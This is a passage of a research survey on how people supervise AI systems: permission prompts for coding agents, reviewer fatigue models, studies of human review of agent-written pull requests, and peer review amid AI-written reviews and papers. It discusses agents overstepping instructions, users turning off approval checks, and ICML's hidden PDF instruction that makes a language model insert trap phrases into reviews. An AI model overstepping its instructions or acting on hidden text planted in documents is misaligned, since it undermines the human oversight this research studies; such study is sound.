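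The better argument for reviewing plans is that people may be more able to judge a plan than individual commands. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers step in while an agent is working, 65 percent named a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 54 percent a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to have far more opinions about the direction of the work than about individual commands. But approving a plan leaves the commands unchecked, and an agent can depart from a plan the user read carefully.

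### Supervising without approving

By June 2026, 62 percent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Skipping the checks differs from rubber-stamping because nobody is approving the individual actions, but it is less clear whether it amounts to no supervision.

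Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that some people who stop approving each action are still watching the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for newcomers. Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong.

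The reasons for interrupting partly support this. The most common, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which requires following the work. Another 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the increase may also reflect a change in how users stop the agent, because a user who approves every step can answer "no" and has less need to interrupt.

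Watching an agent and interrupting it when necessary works well for reversible mistakes. Only 0.8 percent of agents' actions on Anthropic's public API appeared irreversible, so interrupting late is usually good enough. But an approval prompt matters most before an irreversible action. Watching also takes sustained attention. At the start of 2026, the longest 0.1 percent of Claude Code turns lasted over 45 minutes, and the performance of Mackworth's observers had begun to decline after 30. Still, a drop in approvals per action doesn't by itself show that a team has stopped supervising its agents.

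### How many requests a reviewer can handle

If each request uses up some attention, a system that asks about everything may be less safe than one that asks about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* requests and then tires. After *ℓ* requests, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

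In the model, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards. Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, most chosen to be hard to classify, which an automated guard had scored for risk. When the reviewer checked every action, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42 percent when the reviewer checked only the 64 percent scored as riskiest. For the three capacities tested, the best share to send to the reviewer was between 64 and 72 percent.

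The harm from excess requests in this simulation follows from the fatigue built into it. A cruder check uses the rates Anthropic measured. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a session, four of them dangerous and spread evenly. If the user catches 17 percent of dangerous actions during the first 50 prompts and 5 percent afterwards, they catch an average of 0.32 when asked about all 200 actions. If a filter passes on only 40 requests, including three of the four dangerous ones, the user catches an average of 0.51. If it passes on just one of the four, the average is 0.17, which is worse than asking about everything. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) assumes a different model of fatigue and also concludes that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

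Oversight therefore depends more on whatever filters the requests. In the OpenAI snapshot, an automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and refused the other seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases. Only three requests reached a person. In a separate test on synthetic cases of agents overstepping their instructions, Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer correctly refused about 90 percent. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic in reducing interruptions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) notes that users often have little or no control over such reviewers.

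Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers, either. Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules in advance (allow, ask or never) for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They faced 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, yet blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 40 percent in the other group. The comparison isn't perfect, because their own rules determined which actions they saw.

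*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and track approvals per hour, time per item, override rates and the detection of planted errors. Such a cap could prevent the late-session decline, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. That is below the 20 percent used in Turan's model for a completely worn-out reviewer.

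## How people review AI-written code

Unlike a permission prompt, a pull request presents a finished change and can wait until someone has time to read it. Public repositories also record every step, so researchers can follow hundreds of reviewers for months without questioning them. But these records don't show whether the code was sound, and researchers who have studied them disagree about whether review of AI-written code is getting weaker.

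### The traces a pull request leaves

On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code, a developer or an agent prepares a change on a separate branch and opens a pull request. Automated tests usually run first. Reviewers can then comment on specific lines or on the whole change, or submit a formal review labelled "approved", "changes requested" or "commented". The author responds with new commits (saved edits), the reviewer may look again, and someone merges the change or closes the pull request without merging it. The same person can review a pull request several times. GitHub timestamps each event, so the delay between opening and review is easy to measure, but the reviewer may have spent little of that time reading the code.

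An approval without comments is the hardest review record to interpret, because a reviewer who studies a change for an hour and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who barely looks at it.

Silent approval was common before coding agents arrived. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (LGTM means "looks good to me"), Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7 percent had comment-free reviews. In a manual check, they found that superficial review was 3.5 times as common among comment-free reviews as among commented ones. Pull requests without comments also tended to have more commits added after approval, which the reviewer could not have seen. However, the bug reports and tasks linked to them were not reopened significantly more often. Graphite, which sells code review tools, reports a lower figure,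 with 49 percent of pull requests merged since January 2023 approved without any comment. Its customers may not be typical, and some of that code was probably AI-written. Still, a project that approves half of its AI-written changes without comment may have had the same rate before it used AI.

### Rising approvals among repeat reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines whether individual reviewers grow more lenient as they see more agent code. It uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents submitted to GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (a rough measure of popularity). For the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests, the study compares each person's early reviews with their later ones. The 11,429 reviews span about seven months, mostly in the first half of 2025.

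| Measure | Periods compared | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that request changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median delay from opening to review | First and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The percentages are shares of review events, not of pull requests. Approvals made up 42.4 percent of reviews, and most of the rest carried only comments. If a reviewer comments twice on every change and then approves it, one review in three is an approval. If the same reviewer later comments only once before approving, the share rises to one in two, although every change was approved in both periods. The observed rise in the approval share could therefore have happened without any increase in the acceptance rate.

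The shift for a typical reviewer was also smaller than the table suggests. The median reviewer contributed 17 reviews, or one or two per tenth of their history, so the most active reviewers weigh heavily in the pooled figures. When Yu and colleagues split each history in half and gave every reviewer equal weight, the approval share rose from 30.5 to 36.6 percent. About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest did not change.

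For comparison, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. In January 2025, the approval share was 30.7 percent for agent changes and 37.8 percent for human ones. By June, the human share had fallen to 29.1 percent and the agent share was about ten points above that. Growing leniency towards all pull requests can't explain this reversal. But the comparison follows the whole pool of reviewers, not individuals, because only 26 people had reviewed enough agent changes in both periods for a paired test.

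Yu and colleagues had no measure of how good the agents' code was. All the agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers had good reason to approve more of it.

### More human review, often by the person who asked for the code

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12 percent by February 2026, which seems to be the opposite of a slide into rubber-stamping. The share for human changes hardly moved and was slightly higher in February 2026, at roughly 14 percent. The study sampled 3,000 repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests, and retrieved the full history of 2,860 of them up to February 2026.

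A minority of projects accounts for most of this shift, since the median project merged almost nothing unreviewed in any month. In May 2025, 34 percent of the projects with agent changes merged all of them without review, and in February 2026 13 percent did. Projects also seem to have chosen which changes to merge without review. Those that merged any unreviewed changes skipped review for 69 percent of agents' test changes but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. The rates for human changes varied little by type.

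The trends that Agarwal's and Yu's groups found are compatible, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as opposites. Agarwal's group counted merged changes that nobody had reviewed, while Yu's group looked only at reviews that took place. A project can start sending all agent changes to a person while that person becomes quicker to approve them. The two datasets also overlap for only about three months, and in both, agent changes took longer to get through over time. In Agarwal's repositories, the median time to merge an agent change grew from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

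A review counts for less when the reviewer is the person who wanted the change. Agarwal and colleagues grouped merged pull requests by who took part in the discussion and averaged each group's share across projects.

| People in the discussion | Agent changes | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
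| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The first row is well above 12 percent because it covers the whole period, including the early months, and counts a small project as heavily as a large one.)

Whether agents have made independent review rarer depends on who counts as the author of an agent's change. If the agent is a tool, the developer who invoked it is the author, and that developer's review is self-review. Only the last two rows then count as independent review, and they add up to 25.4 percent for agent changes and 48 percent for human ones. If the agent is the author, the same reviews by that developer count as independent. Including the second row raises the figure for agent changes to 65.5 percent, above the figure for human changes.

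Neither definition fits perfectly. The invoking developer didn't write the lines, so they can be surprised by them in a way that an author rereading their own work can't. But that developer also wrote the instructions. If they misunderstood the problem, the agent probably built the wrong thing as instructed, and the developer will find that it matches what they asked for. They also want the change merged. So an invoking developer may catch a reasonable share of coding slips but very few mistaken requirements, although none of these studies measured either rate. For mistaken requirements, it is safer to treat the developer as the author, and by that definition agent changes get about half as much independent review as human ones.

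Even the trend over time depends on such choices. Among agent changes that a person reviewed, the share reviewed only by the developer who invoked the agent fell modestly. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from more changes being reviewed at all, and much less from additional people reviewing them.

### All repositories or matched ones

The measured rate of human review can depend as much on the choice of repositories as on the definition of a reviewer. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) also used AIDev in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Across 33,596 agent pull requests, 61.4 percent had no recorded review, AI agents alone reviewed about 23 percent, and people took part in reviewing only 15.9 percent. But in repositories that contained both agent and human pull requests, people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agent ones and 30.8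 percent of the human ones.

The difference comes from where agents work. Subtracting the matched repositories from the total leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, and people took part in about 10 percent of those. A large share of agent changes evidently goes to projects where little review is recorded. The 15.9 percent figure fairly describes agent changes as a whole, which matters to anyone who uses the software, but it is weak evidence of whether a given reviewer treats an agent's change differently from a colleague's.

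Both figures are probably too low, because Duma and colleagues counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. By that rule, a typical approval in the five projects from the 2024 baseline would not have counted as a review. The results also depend heavily on how comments are filtered. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) filtered them differently for the same number of AIDev pull requests and found reviewer feedback on 7,408, or 22 percent.

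People wrote different kinds of comments on agent changes than on human changes. In the matched repositories, 25.9 percent of human comments on agent changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6 percent on human changes. Duma and colleagues classify most of the rest as direct human review, but that category includes remarks like "thanks" and "lgtm" as well as detailed criticism. A count of comments therefore includes instructions for doing the work as well as reviews of it.

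Reports that agent code gets more discussion can overstate human review, because agents write some of that discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 inline conversations in 300 projects and found that conversations ran 11.8 percent longer when people reviewed agent code than when they reviewed human code. Agents wrote part of the extra text. They replied to the reviewer in two thirds of these conversations, and some exchanges were unproductive. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't open one.

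Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6 percent of conversations about human code led to a related change right after the reviewer's opening comments, compared with 17.5 percent for agent code. Most of the conversations about agent code were still going at that point, so the lower figure doesn't show that reviewers' comments had less effect. A more telling difference is that reviewers asked questions to understand the change in 31 percent of first comments on human code and 17 percent on agent code. They may have been less curious about agents' reasoning, or seen little use in asking an agent why it had done something. The dataset contains only conversations, so it leaves out every change that reviewers approved without comment.

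A study by Khelifi and colleagues, summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), did include pull requests without comments. People intervened in a smaller share of agent pull requests than of human ones, and the median pull request had no inline comments in any group. Together with Zhong's finding, this suggests that people step in less often on agent changes but have longer exchanges when they do.

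The most recent data come from projects that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) tracked merged pull requests at 224 organisations up to June 2026 and counted a review only if it came from a person other than the author. The review rate for changes with no sign of AI use was near 80 percent, about the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes with visible AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors produced it. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of changes from the 42 accounts that used automation to merge 300 or more in a quarter, down from about half in early 2024, although the decline was smaller in repositories that were active throughout.

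Reviewers left fewer comments per line of code almost everywhere. By June 2026, inline comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early-2024 level for changes with visible AI use, and to 46 percent for the rest. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the median regular contributor rose to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35 percent (1 / 2.83). The figures cover somewhat different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with reviewers putting in about as much effort as before on nearly three times as much code.

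### How developers explain it

The conflicting trends led Agarwal and colleagues to look for causes in what developers write. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, kept those about code review, and had language models label passages in a random sample of 3,100. They then built a causal model, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links. Each link is a claim that more of one factor raises or lowers another.

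The model starts with volume. In it, long queues and polished code lead to shallower reading, and people who write less code may lose reviewing skill. Reviewers also become less willing to do the job well when the queue never ends and when they spend more of the day on review to keep up. Scepticism makes them read more closely, and it tends to grow when they see an agent give different answers to the same request. Agent code also often arrives without an explanation of why it was written that way, so reviewers have to reconstruct the intent before judging whether the code fulfils it. This makes review slower and less reliable even when they are trying hard.

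Several of these links form loops. A shallow review teaches the reviewer little and adds code that nobody on the team understands, so the next change is harder to judge and more likely to get another shallow review. Close reading builds skill that improves later reviews. In this account, which loop a team enters depends largely on its review policy rather than on the technology. The policy's side effects depend on its design. Requiring a person to approve every change lengthens the queue, but limiting that requirement to risky changes can shorten it.

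The model is useful mainly because it separates cases that look identical in the record. For example, a fast merge can come from a skilled reviewer, an inattentive one, or a tool that has replaced the reviewer. But the model is still a set of hypotheses, because Agarwal and colleagues tested none of its links. Its sources are opinions, some of which came from companies that sell products and some of which may have been written by AI.

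### Better code, workload or habituation

Three explanations could account for the rising approvals. Agents may have started to write better code. Growing queues may have left reviewers with less time for each change. Or reviewers may have become habituated after many uneventful reviews and stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. They argue that reviewers whose trust was well founded would approve more changes but inspect them as deeply as before.

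A decline in review comments is weaker evidence of less careful review than it looks. People comment mostly when they find something wrong or unclear, so an equally careful reviewer would leave fewer comments on better code. Reviewers whose approval share rose most also cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56), but part of that correlation is expected, because approvals seldom need an explanation and change requests nearly always do. Some of the missing comments may not have been criticism. More than a quarter of human comments on agent changes in Duma's data were instructions to AI tools, so a drop in those instructions could in principle account for the whole 22 percent decline in comments.

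Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time. In a regression for each reviewer, the number of agent changes already reviewed predicted approval, while the date added almost nothing. If the agents had simply improved month by month, the date should have mattered. But a reviewer's experience grows with time, and 17 reviews are very few for separating the two. Experience can also lead to better code, because developers learn which tasks an agent handles well and how to describe them. If many of the reviewers had requested the changes themselves, as Agarwal's figures suggest, the code they reviewed would improve with practice even if the agent stayed the same.

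Comparisons between agents give mixed support to the explanation that the code improved. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, studied 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 Python repositories. The chance of a merge didn't change significantly as each repository continued to use agents. But over calendar time, merge rates rose for GitHub's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code and fell for OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor. Yu's approval shifts follow a similar order, with a rise of 9.1 points for Copilot, 1.8 for Codex and a slight fall for Cursor, as one would expect if Copilot's code had improved most. However, people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Codex and Devin by similar amounts, 8.7 to 9.8 points, which suggests a change in the reviewers. That result rests on only 75 reviewer-agent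 pairs, so neither pattern is decisive.

Merge rates can rise because reviewers become lax or because agents improve. In early 2025, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects merged 83.8 percent of Claude Code's pull requests and 91 percent of comparable human ones, so agents had room to improve. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged agent changes introduced bugs about as often as human changes, or slightly less often, so reviewers who readily approved agent code were not obviously reckless. But these findings compare agents with people, and the question about Yu's reviewers is whether agents' later changes were better than their earlier ones.

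Workload explains the delays best. Agent changes waited longer in both Yu's and Agarwal's data, and the median time to merge a human change also rose, from about five hours to eight. Reviewers may also be deliberately delaying some agent changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they based their effort on whether a person had explained the change, tested it and taken responsibility for it. When these were missing, they were more likely to defer the change, pass it on or reject it.

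Workload explains the approvals less well. Tired reviewers with long queues should approve human changes more readily too, but approvals of those declined. In Yu's data, longer delays were only very weakly correlated with more approval (0.08), and this could be due to chance. The comparison with human changes also has a weakness, since changes labelled as human may include undetected AI work of poor quality. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which projects under pressure from AI-generated contributions merged 18 percent fewer changes from one-time contributors than expected. If reviewers became stricter with strangers while agents' changes came increasingly from trusted colleagues, the approval rates for human and agent changes could cross without anyone becoming habituated.

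Habituation remains plausible because it fits both the experience effect and the similar shifts across agents, and because laboratory work has shown that people detect a smaller share of faults when faults become rare. The repository data don't establish it. They are stronger evidence that reviewers are spreading their attention over more code, and they don't show how much the code improved. They also come mostly from 2025, and the agents now in use are far more capable.

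Repeatedly measuring how often the same reviewers catch flaws of known difficulty would help distinguish the three explanations. If agents have improved, reviewers should catch the same share of flawed changes as before but see fewer of them. If workload is the cause, the catch rate should fall when the queue is long and recover when it clears, for both human and agent code. If reviewers have become habituated, the rate should fall with each run of uneventful agent changes, even when the queue is short, and recover after a reviewer learns of a flaw they missed. This test requires knowing in advance which changes are flawed, which nobody does in ordinary repositories. Bugs found after merging can be used instead, but the results are slower and less complete.

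## Peer review under a flood of AI-assisted papers

Peer review can become a rubber stamp even when referees reject most papers. Referees at the large machine-learning conferences turn down about three papers in four, whereas code reviewers approve most of the changes they see. But a conference that accepts roughly the same share every year will reject most papers even if its referees stop reading closely, and sound papers may then be hardly more likely to get in than flawed ones. Several conferences publish their reviews, so researchers have been able to search them for signs of less careful reading.

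### How a conference reaches a decision

In computer science, a conference paper is a full publication, often as prestigious as a journal article. Authors submit by a common deadline, and the organisers assign each paper to about four reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers wrote a critique, scored the paper from 1 to 6 and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. After the authors had replied and the reviewers had discussed the paper, an area chair summarised the reviews and recommended a decision, and more senior chairs made the final decision. ICML expects reviewers to read the whole body of a paper but not necessarily its appendices. Journals have no common deadline, and an editor recruits referees for each manuscript and can ask for several rounds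 of revision.

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 128% |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 277% |
| International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68% |
| Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | about half the 2026 figure (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) | about 100% |

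The ICML counts are from Kim and colleagues and the ICLR counts from ICLR's fact sheet. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives that year's total, and Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, give the one for 2020. The AAAI figures come from Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

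Organisers have kept up the number of reviews per paper by recruiting more reviewers. ICLR's retrospective on its 2026 process (ICLR, 2026) counts 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, or about four per paper and four per reviewer. Its list of reviewers grew by only 18 percent that year, far less than its submissions. ICML's reviewers wrote about five reviews each, and AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Verma notes that early-career researchers do much of this work, unpaid, and more than a third of respondents to a survey after ICML 2026 had no doctorate.

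Much of the new demand for reviews comes from authors who can't help with the reviewing. According to ICLR's explanation of its 2027 rules, about 20 percent of the papers submitted in 2026 had no author on the reviewing committee. Reviewers also have little time. For the 2027 conference, ICLR set a paper deadline of 25 September 2026 and released the reviews on 5 November, which left 41 days to assign the papers and review them.

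### Fluent writing as a failing signal

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) measures how much language models have increased the output of papers. The researchers used 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. Of these, 1.2 million came from arXiv, the main repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, an average of about 15,000 a month. By arXiv's own count, monthly submissions passed 24,000 in October 2024.

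Kusumegi and colleagues searched abstracts for word patterns typical of language models and counted authors as adopters from their first paper that showed these patterns. Adopters then posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv than similar non-adopters, 53 percent more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60 percent more on the social science server SSRN. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89 percent, which is consistent with the models mainly saving people the work of writing in a second language. The comparison doesn't show that the models caused the increase, because people may turn to a model when they already have more to write up.

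Kusumegi's team also tested whether complex writing still indicates good research. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and judged quality by whether a preprint had reached a peer-reviewed venue by mid-2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

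Referees who used to take assured prose as a sign of careful work can therefore no longer rely on it, much as code reviewers can no longer rely on tidy variable names. But the measures of quality here are peer reviewers' verdicts, so if elaborate AI-assisted papers did worse, the reviewers weren't simply being taken in by the style. They may have noticed weak content or just disliked the prose. The data also end before the current generation of models, whose writing is much harder to tell from a person's.

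*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on about 2.5 million papers published between 2015 and 2025. But reviewers' workload depends on how many papers arrive, whether or not the science in them has changed.

### Disagreement that predates AI

Ordinary review committees often disagree about the same paper, so conflicting reviews don't prove that somebody didn't read it, although authors often think they do. NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees decide on the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 percent, although the conference had grown more than fivefold.

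In 2014, each committee accepted a share *a* of about 26 percent of the duplicated papers. Had both drawn lots, they would have disagreed on

2 × *a* × (1 − *a*) = 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 38%

So the committees did better than chance, but not by much. Cortes and Lawrence later followed up the 2014 papers and found that reviewers' scores predicted citations for the rejected papers but not for the accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

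All of this happened before ChatGPT, so conflicting verdicts aren't a sign that review has declined. Less disagreement wouldn't be reassuring either, because reviewers may agree only because they consulted the same model.

### Reviews written by a model

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) reports the results of running an AI-text detector on the public reviews for ICLR 2026. The detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21 percent, as fully AI-generated, and more than half as showing some AI involvement. Emi works for Pangram, which sells the detector, but false alarms on human writing can't explain a number that large. In a test on ICLR reviews from 2022, the detector misclassified about 1 in 10,000 human reviews as heavily AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, 76,000 human reviews would have produced about eight false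 alarms.

If the AI-written reviews were distributed at random among papers with four reviews each, about 61 percent of papers would have received at least one (1 − 0.79⁴), and about 0.2 percent would have received only AI-written reviews.

The detector identifies who wrote a review, but not who judged the paper. A reviewer may have read the paper closely, noted objections and asked a model to write them up. Emi argues that many reviewers handed over the judgement too, citing the higher scores in reviews with more AI text. But reviewers who save time with AI may be more lenient anyway, or may have been assigned different papers.

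ICML 2026 offers a better test because it had two rules for reviewers. One banned language models altogether, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for finding strengths and weaknesses or drafting the review. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF, visible to a language model but not to a person, to include two particular phrases in any review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of a given pair was below one in ten billion. Staff also checked every match by hand. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

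The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. Of them, 398 were reviewing because they had submitted papers, and ICML rejected their 497 papers. A match is close to proof that the reviewer gave the PDF to a model and copied its output. It doesn't prove that the reviewer hadn't read the paper, and the organisers said they had not judged the quality of the flagged reviews.

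It also doesn't measure how common the practice was, because the trap was public knowledge for almost the entire review period and a reviewer who reworded the output would have escaped detection. Kim and colleagues report two other measures for the same ban.

| Measure | Result under the ban | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews | Output copied from a model that had read the PDF |
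| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of 732 reviewers | Any use that people admit to |
| Pangram's detector | about 48% of sampled reviews | Text that looks wholly or partly AI-written |

The survey probably understates the problem, because highly rated reviewers were overrepresented and the organisers excluded people they had caught. The detector may overstate the problem if it flags reviews that were only polished with AI. Any single figure for AI use in reviewing therefore depends as much on how AI use is defined as on what reviewers did.

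### Whether AI assistance changed the verdicts

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial. Among reviewers willing to work under either rule, they assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to limited use, then compared the two groups' reviews of the same 940 papers. Average scores differed by 0.002 points on the six-point scale, and average confidence differed just as little. A second comparison randomised papers instead of reviewers, and acceptance rates were 27.0 percent under the ban and 26.5 percent without it. Area chairs rated reviews slightly higher where AI was allowed, and those reviews were about 7 percent longer.

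This trial is the best evidence that allowing AI hasn't distorted decisions, but it tested a rule that many reviewers ignored. The detector classed 48.2 percent of reviews as human-written in the group banned from using AI and 35.4 percent in the group allowed to use it, so the rule changed only about one review in eight. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in scores between the groups runs from −0.067 to 0.071. If the whole effect came through that eighth of reviews, AI text could still shift a score by about half a point in either direction (0.07 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55).

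The trial also had no independent standard to check the reviews against. Area chairs' ratings tended to rise with the length of the review, so they may just prefer longer reviews. In the survey, 84 percent of reviewers who used a model said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. But 41 percent of reviewers under the permissive rule had used one to check technical correctness, where a model's mistakes do the most damage, and one respondent admitted that a model had sometimes led them to change their final judgement.

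### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Fabricated references are a more concrete sign, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. GPTZero, another detection company, ran an automated check on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the tool flagged citations it couldn't find in academic databases or on the web, and GPTZero's staff then examined each one. They confirmed 100 fabrications in 53 papers, about 1 percent of those accepted. Shmatko and colleagues list fabricated citations with authors named "John Doe and Jane Smith" and "Firstname Lastname". At least 13 of the 100 fabrications came from a single paper.

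GPTZero counted only what its staff had confirmed, so its total is closer to a minimum. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) counted references to works that don't exist and references with substantially wrong author lists. It found at least two likely cases in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025. Some award-winning papers also contained them. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 affected papers at language-technology conferences, with a sharp rise in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 17 such references at one computing-education conference in 2026, up from 3 the year before.

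Careless checking can inflate counts of invented citations. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), 17 percent of 5,514 citations in AI survey papers failed an automated lookup, but 78.5 percent of those failures came from errors in extracting text from the PDF. Only 5.1 percent of the failures were entirely invented citations, which is fewer than one in a hundred of all the citations checked.

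A fabricated reference in an accepted paper proves only that none of the three or more reviewers looked up that entry, or that none of them got the paper stopped over it. They may still have checked the proofs and experiments with care, and few referees have ever looked up every reference. Russinovich's team also audited final versions, which authors prepare after acceptance, so reviewers may never have seen some of the entries. The share of fabricated references that reviewers catch remains unknown, because a count of accepted papers leaves out any that reviewers rejected for the same fault. Measuring it requires manuscripts with errors inserted on purpose.

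Some papers written entirely by a model have also passed review. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) describes submitting three fully AI-generated manuscripts to an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' agreement. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept much weaker papers than the main conference, and people had chosen which three manuscripts to submit. NeurIPS mentions that Pangram's detector classed about 1 percent of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026 as AI-generated, which would be around 50 papers. But accepting an AI-written paper is a failure of review only if the paper is flawed, which a detector doesn't measure.

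### Longer reviews, fewer separate objections

Reviews at ICLR and NeurIPS have grown longer since ChatGPT appeared, according to earlier work cited in *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026), but length is a poor sign of careful reviewing. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) scored 4,334 reviews and found that length correlated only weakly with how well reviewers supported their claims (0.16) or how often the claims were right (0.30). The reviewer's stated confidence was an even poorer guide. A summary is the easiest part of a review to get from a model, and *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that ICLR reviewers have spent more of their text summarising the paper since 2023, most noticeably those with the lowest confidence.

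Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, had a language model rate the reasoning in ICLR reviews from 1 to 5. The average was 3.03 in both 2021 and 2022, then fell to 2.91 in 2023 and 2.80 in 2025. This is weak evidence of decline, because the model had no access to the papers and couldn't check whether a criticism was correct, and an earlier version of the model matched its labels on only a third of the reviews.

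Gusev's own study measures how often reviewers of the same paper find the same problems. A language model extracted the problems listed in each review and matched those that were the same. Overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list, so two reviews with seven problems each and one in common overlap by 14 percent. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0 percent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 percent for 2027. Reviews still listed about seven problems each, but a third review added only 5.5 that were not in the other two, down from 6.1.

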